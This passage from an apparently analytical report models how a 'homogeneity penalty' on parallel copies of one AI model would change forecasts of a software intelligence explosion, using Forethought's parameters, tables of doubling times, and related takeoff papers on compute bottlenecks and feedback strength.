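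The closest existing result is discouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* tested agents on four tasks, one of which was to improve the training of nanochat, another small language model. Four parallel agents did no better on that task than one. But the paper compared their best scores, so the four may have reached the same score sooner, and a test with four agents is weak evidence about how thousands would perform.

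NanoGPT is a flawed test of variety because people have competed publicly to train it faster, and models may have read about their improvements. Copies could then appear to have a wide range of ideas because they remember the work of a varied human population. The public record is still useful, though. In the longer paper behind his essay, Trammell suggests studying past improvements to see which ones could have been found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones. The more they depended on one another, the less even a perfectly varied and well-organised population of agents could have gained by working in parallel.

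## What a homogeneity penalty would do to a software intelligence explosion

If copies of one model work worse in parallel than people do, the effect on takeoff depends on how the share of effort they waste changes as their number grows. A constant loss of nine tenths would slow a laboratory's progress, but that progress could still accelerate. If the copies instead waste little at first and more with each doubling of their number, progress might slow down over time.

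The calculations below are this report's own, but they use Forethought's median values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and r = 1.2). They start from Forethought's worked example, in which 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast replace each researcher and software progress becomes about 15 times as fast.

### Three forms of penalty

The simplest form is a constant discount. Suppose copies waste nine tenths of their effort whether there are a thousand of them or a million. Ten copies then do the useful work of one, and the pace of progress is multiplied by

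$$0.1^{\lambda\alpha} = 0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.5$$

The initial speed-up falls from about 15 to 7.6. Doubling the copies still doubles the useful ones, so r remains 1.2 and the feedback loop is as strong as before, but everything takes twice as long.

The second form is a lower exponent. If λ is 0.4 for copies, the initial speed-up is

$$30^{0.4 \times 0.5} \times 30^{0.5} \approx 2.0 \times 5.5 \approx 11$$

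This is a smaller loss than the constant discount causes, but r falls to 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8, so each doubling of software now takes about 3.5 per cent longer than the one before, where previously it took less time. Doubling times stop shrinking once λ falls to β/α = 0.5.

The third form of the penalty is a cap, beyond which extra copies add nothing. A cap arises in Trammell's model when the number of researchers outgrows the tools for coordinating them. Progress is the same as without a penalty until the cap is reached. After that, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so each doubling takes at least 19 per cent longer than the last ($2^{0.25} \approx 1.19$).

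The table shows how long a laboratory would take, using software improvements alone, to make as much AI progress as three years at the recent pace would bring. It follows the procedure in Forethought's simulations, which calculates each doubling time from the previous one. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of total progress equals 24 software doublings. The limit on software improvement is set 88 doublings away, which corresponds to the middle of Forethought's range.

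| Penalty on copies | Initial speed-up | r at the start | Months for three years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Nine tenths of effort always wasted | 7.6 | 1.2 | 8 |
| λ of 0.5 | 13 | 1.0 | 7 |
| λ of 0.4 | 11 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Cap at about 1,000 times the starting number | 15 | 1.2 | 13 |

If we started from Forethought's more cautious median speed-up of 8, the times would be about 1.9 times as long, both without a penalty and with the same penalties.

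The laboratory with a λ of 0.4 starts faster than the one with the constant discount, but after about five doublings, or six weeks, each further doubling takes it longer. An early measurement of how much AI copies speed up research could therefore be misleading, because it might show a speed-up of 11 in a laboratory that is about to slow down and only 7.6 in one that is about to accelerate.

The pace of progress doesn't change suddenly when r drops below 1, because r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, not how fast it is to begin with. At a λ of 0.4, a laboratory would still make three years' worth of progress in just over a year, because it starts out much faster than the recent pace. Even without an extra penalty, r falls below 1 after about 15 doublings, as software approaches its limit.

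The cap's effect depends almost entirely on where it is set. With a cap at 1,000 times the starting number, the laboratory completes the first ten doublings in under two months and needs almost a year for the other 14. If the cap already applied to the starting population, three years' worth of progress would take about eight years, which is slower than progress today because neither the chips nor the useful workforce would be growing.

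### Whether r would really fall

The drop in r from 1.2 to 0.8 depends on β staying at 0.25. Forethought does not keep β fixed in its simulations. It samples r and λα independently, so a simulation with a λα of 0.2 can still have an r of 1.2. This implies a β of about 0.17, which means ideas get harder to find more slowly than in the median case.

Forethought's reason is that its best evidence concerns r, which it estimates by comparing the growth of software with the growth of the research workforce. If human researchers get in each other's way more than Forethought assumed, ideas must have been getting harder to find more slowly than it assumed, because those researchers still produced the improvements on record. A lower λ therefore implies a lower β, and the estimate of r doesn't change.

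Holding r fixed while lowering λ makes sense for uncertainty about the human λ, but not for a penalty that begins when copies replace people, because changing the researchers doesn't change how hard past improvements were to find. If λ is 0.4 and r stays at 1.2, three years' worth of progress takes 6 months, compared with 13 months if β stays at 0.25. Forethought's simulations don't model a heavy homogeneity penalty of this kind, even though their range for λα goes down to 0.15.

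If the only thing that changes is λ, then

$$r_{\text{copies}} = r_{\text{people}} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{copies}}}{\lambda_{\text{people}}}$$

At Forethought's median, progress accelerates as long as the λ for copies is more than 83 per cent (1/1.2) of the human λ, whatever the human λ is. If the human λ were 0.9, copies would need a λ above 0.75, and if it were 0.3, they would need one above 0.25. A forecaster could therefore learn more from comparing copies with people on the same research than from estimating either λ alone precisely.

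Copies avoid talent dilution, which offsets some of the penalty for sameness. If dilution lowers the human exponent by a fifth, as in the earlier example, copies could lose up to a third of their exponent to sameness before progress stopped accelerating.

Forethought draws the starting value of r from a wide range, a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, and 58 per cent of draws are above 1. If λ were a third lower for copies than for people, r would have to start above 1.5 to compensate, which it does in 40 per cent of draws. A penalty of that size would therefore make initial acceleration less likely, but would not rule it out.

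Shared blind spots might instead put some improvements out of reach altogether. Suppose copies could make only 44 of the remaining 88 doublings. They would complete the first 24 in about five months instead of four, so an observer would see little wrong for some time, but only 20 would remain. This may be too pessimistic, since the copies would be training new models, which might have different blind spots. But the new models would escape the limit only if training removed the old blind spots, which is uncertain when the copies prepare the training data.

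### Better researchers and faster ones

Forethought's model also converts every software improvement into an equivalent number of copies. A penalty on λ therefore reduces the benefit of all improvements, including those that make each copy faster or more capable, even though similarity between copies is no reason to discount those.

In an online discussion of the model, Davidson agreed with a reader that much of the progress, and probably most of it, would come from more intelligent researchers. The model converts gains in researchers' productivity into an equivalent increase in their number. In Davidson's example, one standard deviation of extra productivity speeds up research as much as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The model counts that gain as a tripling and assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another factor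 of 1.5.

Davidson acknowledged that no number of average researchers could match a genius in this way. He called the assumption that extra copies keep helping without limit extremely unrealistic for literal copies. But he thought it was appropriate when most of the "copies" in the model stand for greater ability, provided that greater ability keeps helping. He hoped the two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out.

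In Davidson's example, a gain in ability that makes progress 1.5 times as fast should still do so when the copies are too similar. Each extra copy would be worth less, so the same gain would be equivalent to more copies. At a λα of 0.3, it takes about 3.9 times as many copies to make progress 1.5 times as fast, and at 0.2 it takes 7.6 times as many. If a modeller lowers λ to account for sameness but doesn't raise the number of copies that the gain is equivalent to, the two changes no longer cancel out.

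One way to correct for this is to split the feedback into two parts. Let $m$ be the share of it that comes from literally running more copies, measured by how much each source contributes to the exponent λα. The penalty then applies only to that share:

$$r_{\text{copies}} = r_{\text{people}}\left[1 - m\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{copies}}}{\lambda_{\text{people}}}\right)\right]$$

If all the feedback comes from extra copies, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces r from 1.2 to 0.8, as before. If half the feedback comes from extra copies, r falls to exactly 1. If a quarter does, r falls to 1.1 and progress still accelerates at first.

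Greenblatt's estimate of the effects of a million-fold rise in effective compute gives a rough idea of $m$. With a λα of 0.3, a thousand times as many copies would make progress about 8 times as fast. Having the copies think four times as fast would double the pace. The copies would also be more capable. If that alone made progress more than about 4 times as fast, literal copies would account for less than half of the feedback.

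Gains in ability might well matter more than the number of researchers. Forethought describes the gain in capability as about three times the gap between a median expert and a top one. One estimate, based on a survey of laboratory researchers, is that closing a single gap by replacing an entire staff of median researchers with top ones would make a laboratory about six times as productive. But these are researchers' guesses about laboratories that don't exist, and Davidson concluded that he might have given too much weight to ability in his own estimate. His median values implied that ten times as much effective training compute would make researchers 4 times as productive, while a calculation from the survey and Greenblatt's figures gave only 2.2.

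*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also criticises the conversion, on the grounds that the number of parallel workers is a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

The parallelization penalty doesn't apply to thinking speed. If the 900-fold increase in thinking came entirely as speed, progress would still be 30 times as fast at a λ of 0.4. If it came entirely as extra copies, progress would be only 3.9 times as fast, compared with 7.7 times under the lighter penalty. The heavier penalty therefore raises the advantage of speed over copies from a factor of about 4 to almost 8. A developer that could take the whole increase as speed would lose nothing from the change in λ, but hardware and experiments limit that choice.

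### When experiments are the bottleneck

All these results assume that extra thinking can keep making up for scarce experiments, though less and less effectively. If it can't, adding copies may stop helping long before their similarity becomes a problem.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses almost the same law of motion as Forethought but allows different degrees of substitution between research compute and labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are good substitutes when σ is above 1, but progress needs both when it is below 1. In Forethought's formula, σ equals 1.

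The condition for accelerating progress differs in each case. The last column of the table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Substitution | Condition for acceleration | λ that copies need |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β | Above 0.25 |
| σ equal to 1 | λα is greater than β | Above 0.5 |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find | No value is enough |

With good substitution, progress would still accelerate if copies had a λ of 0.4, or even 0.3. With poor substitution, the fixed supply of experiments limits research input, so even a λ of 1 would not be enough unless ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. A homogeneity penalty therefore affects the outcome most in the middle case, which Forethought assumes.

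Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they examined how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

A second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. This version estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

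The two versions therefore imply opposite answers about whether an explosion is possible, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Even if σ is below 1, copies matter until the laboratory reaches the limit that experiments set. They could also affect how much the laboratory learns from each experiment. In Forethought's law of motion, λ applies to experiments as well as to labour, so wasting half the experiments on repeated ideas would multiply the pace by $0.5^{0.3}$, or about 0.8. If the wasted share stayed at one half, r would not change.

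In the AI Futures Model, automating more coding helps less and less as the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, so the parallelization penalty on coding matters less too. The model's fastest takeoffs usually happen because research taste improves quickly enough that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, without further help from coding or extra chips.

This happened in 38 per cent of the model's simulations. With median values, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20 per cent longer than the one before. Sameness could slow progress in two ways that a lower λ for coding would not represent. If copies always got a tenth less out of each experiment than a varied group, progress would be slower, but the ratio between one doubling and the next would stay the same. If shared blind spots made taste improve more slowly as the copies became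 more capable, each doubling would take longer relative to the last. The model's builders estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures, not from how well large groups of copies choose experiments.

### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee, thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced the staff. Compute would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough set aside to run the copies.

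The researchers expected AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time that experiments take as the main constraint. The first expected three years of progress to take two years, the fourth expected the same progress to take less than four months, and the third expected 60 years of progress to take three years.

They also disagreed about how much the copies could get out of the same compute. The first researcher expected better-designed experiments to make the experimental part of a project 15 per cent faster, while the third expected them to make it 2 to 4 times as fast. They differed even more about the gains from allocating people and chips better. The third researcher thought this could make a whole project 10 to 100 times as fast, while the fifth expected a gain of 5 per cent. If the third researcher is right, managing the copies well would matter far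 more than a modest change in λ.

Only one of the quoted answers is directly about parallelization. In it, a researcher doubted that more AI researchers would mean proportionately more projects, because the work might be hard to divide and the copies might create work for each other, such as reviewing one another's code. Another researcher thought that workers with the same weights might coordinate better than human employees, since companies lose effort to poor communication and to employees whose goals differ from the company's.

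The imaginary company is also much more varied than one staffed by copies of a single model. It has 30 copies of every employee, so a laboratory with a thousand researchers still has a thousand different minds. The interviews therefore give estimates for abundant labour that is as varied as a human workforce. Forethought used them for two of its estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress, 10 and 28. It didn't reduce either estimate to account for replacing those different people with one model.

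### How close the feedback is to the threshold

The closer r is to 1, the smaller the homogeneity penalty needed to stop progress from accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, suggests that r may be very close to 1.

The paper considers progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, which is how much output a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people hold up the research, and with capability gains alone, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, which is proportional to λ.

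The paper's central estimates of the two ratios are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for progress to keep accelerating. In 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws of the paper's uncertain inputs, both ratios were above 1. The paper cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support one.

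If λ were a third lower for copies than for the people in the historical data, the capability ratio would fall to 2.3, still well above 1, but the efficiency ratio would fall to 0.71. If the paper's estimates of the efficiency ratio follow roughly a log-normal distribution, the share of them above 1 would drop from 56 to about 22 per cent. Homogeneity would then hinder an explosion mainly by making the AI workforce grow too slowly, not by leaving too many tasks to people.

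The table compares this estimate with others the paper collects. The last column assumes that all the feedback comes from extra copies, and shows how far λ could fall, relative to the human λ, before progress stopped accelerating.

| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | Fall in λ that would stop acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | None needed |
| Efficiency of AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 7% |
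| Forethought's adjusted estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 17% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 21% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 47% |

The uncertainty about r is larger than most plausible homogeneity penalties. If the estimate for language models is right, λ could fall from 0.6 to just over 0.3 and progress would still accelerate, but if the estimate for chess is right, progress would not accelerate even if copies worked together as well as people do. The paper's calculations do not include the homogeneity of copies as an input. Of the inputs they do include, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, far more than any other.

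These ratios describe past research, when people did most of the work, so they don't show how strong the feedback from AI researchers is now. AI companies report that their models are speeding up research, but the paper notes that each publishes different statistics and that it is unclear which are useful for forecasting. The paper also leaves out compute for experiments, so the feedback could be weaker than its figures imply.

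The paper contrasts its approach with that of *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham, Trammell et al., 2026), which focuses on measuring how strongly AI progress responds to its inputs, without deriving the response from a detailed model of research tasks. Such measurements from laboratories that already run thousands of copies would include the effects of any duplicated effort and shared errors. They could therefore reveal a weak feedback loop without a separate measure of homogeneity, but they wouldn't show whether homogeneity caused it.

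### If the supply of chips keeps growing

In practice, developers would probably keep buying chips, which would make a homogeneity penalty less damaging. Even if feedback from software were too weak to accelerate progress by itself, progress would continue as long as compute grew.

Kannegieter's test of Davidson's 2023 model gives some idea of how much a stronger parallelization penalty matters. The model includes rising investment and better chips as well as better software. Lowering its exponent for parallel research from 0.7 to 0.1 moved the best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. The delay was longer under the model's conservative settings.

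Five years is a long delay for a policymaker, but small for such an extreme change. At an exponent of 0.1, a thousand researchers count as only two ($1000^{0.1} \approx 2$). In Forethought's model, with a fixed supply of chips, a λ that low for copies would reduce r to 0.2. The two tests also measure different things, since Kannegieter's dates are for the arrival of full automation and Forethought's simulation begins after it.

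Kannegieter's reasons for a heavier penalty had little to do with AI copies. They included inexperienced investors funding hopeless projects, rival companies pursuing the same innovation, and duplicated work in the United States and China. He also cited a study of machine learning which found that doubling the impact of the first ten researchers would take about 2,060 more, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.13. Even if that figure is right for people, r needn't be lower than Forethought thinks, because the measured r came from a human workforce with the same problem. A low human λ would reduce the initial benefit of running many copies, but r would be lower only if λ were lower for copies than for people.

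Compute growth also plays a large part in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which simplifies the AI Futures Model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most of its simulations, AI becomes a thousand to ten million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. The model doesn't test a homogeneity penalty, but its results suggest that a penalty strong enough to prevent a software intelligence explosion could still allow very rapid progress over a decade.
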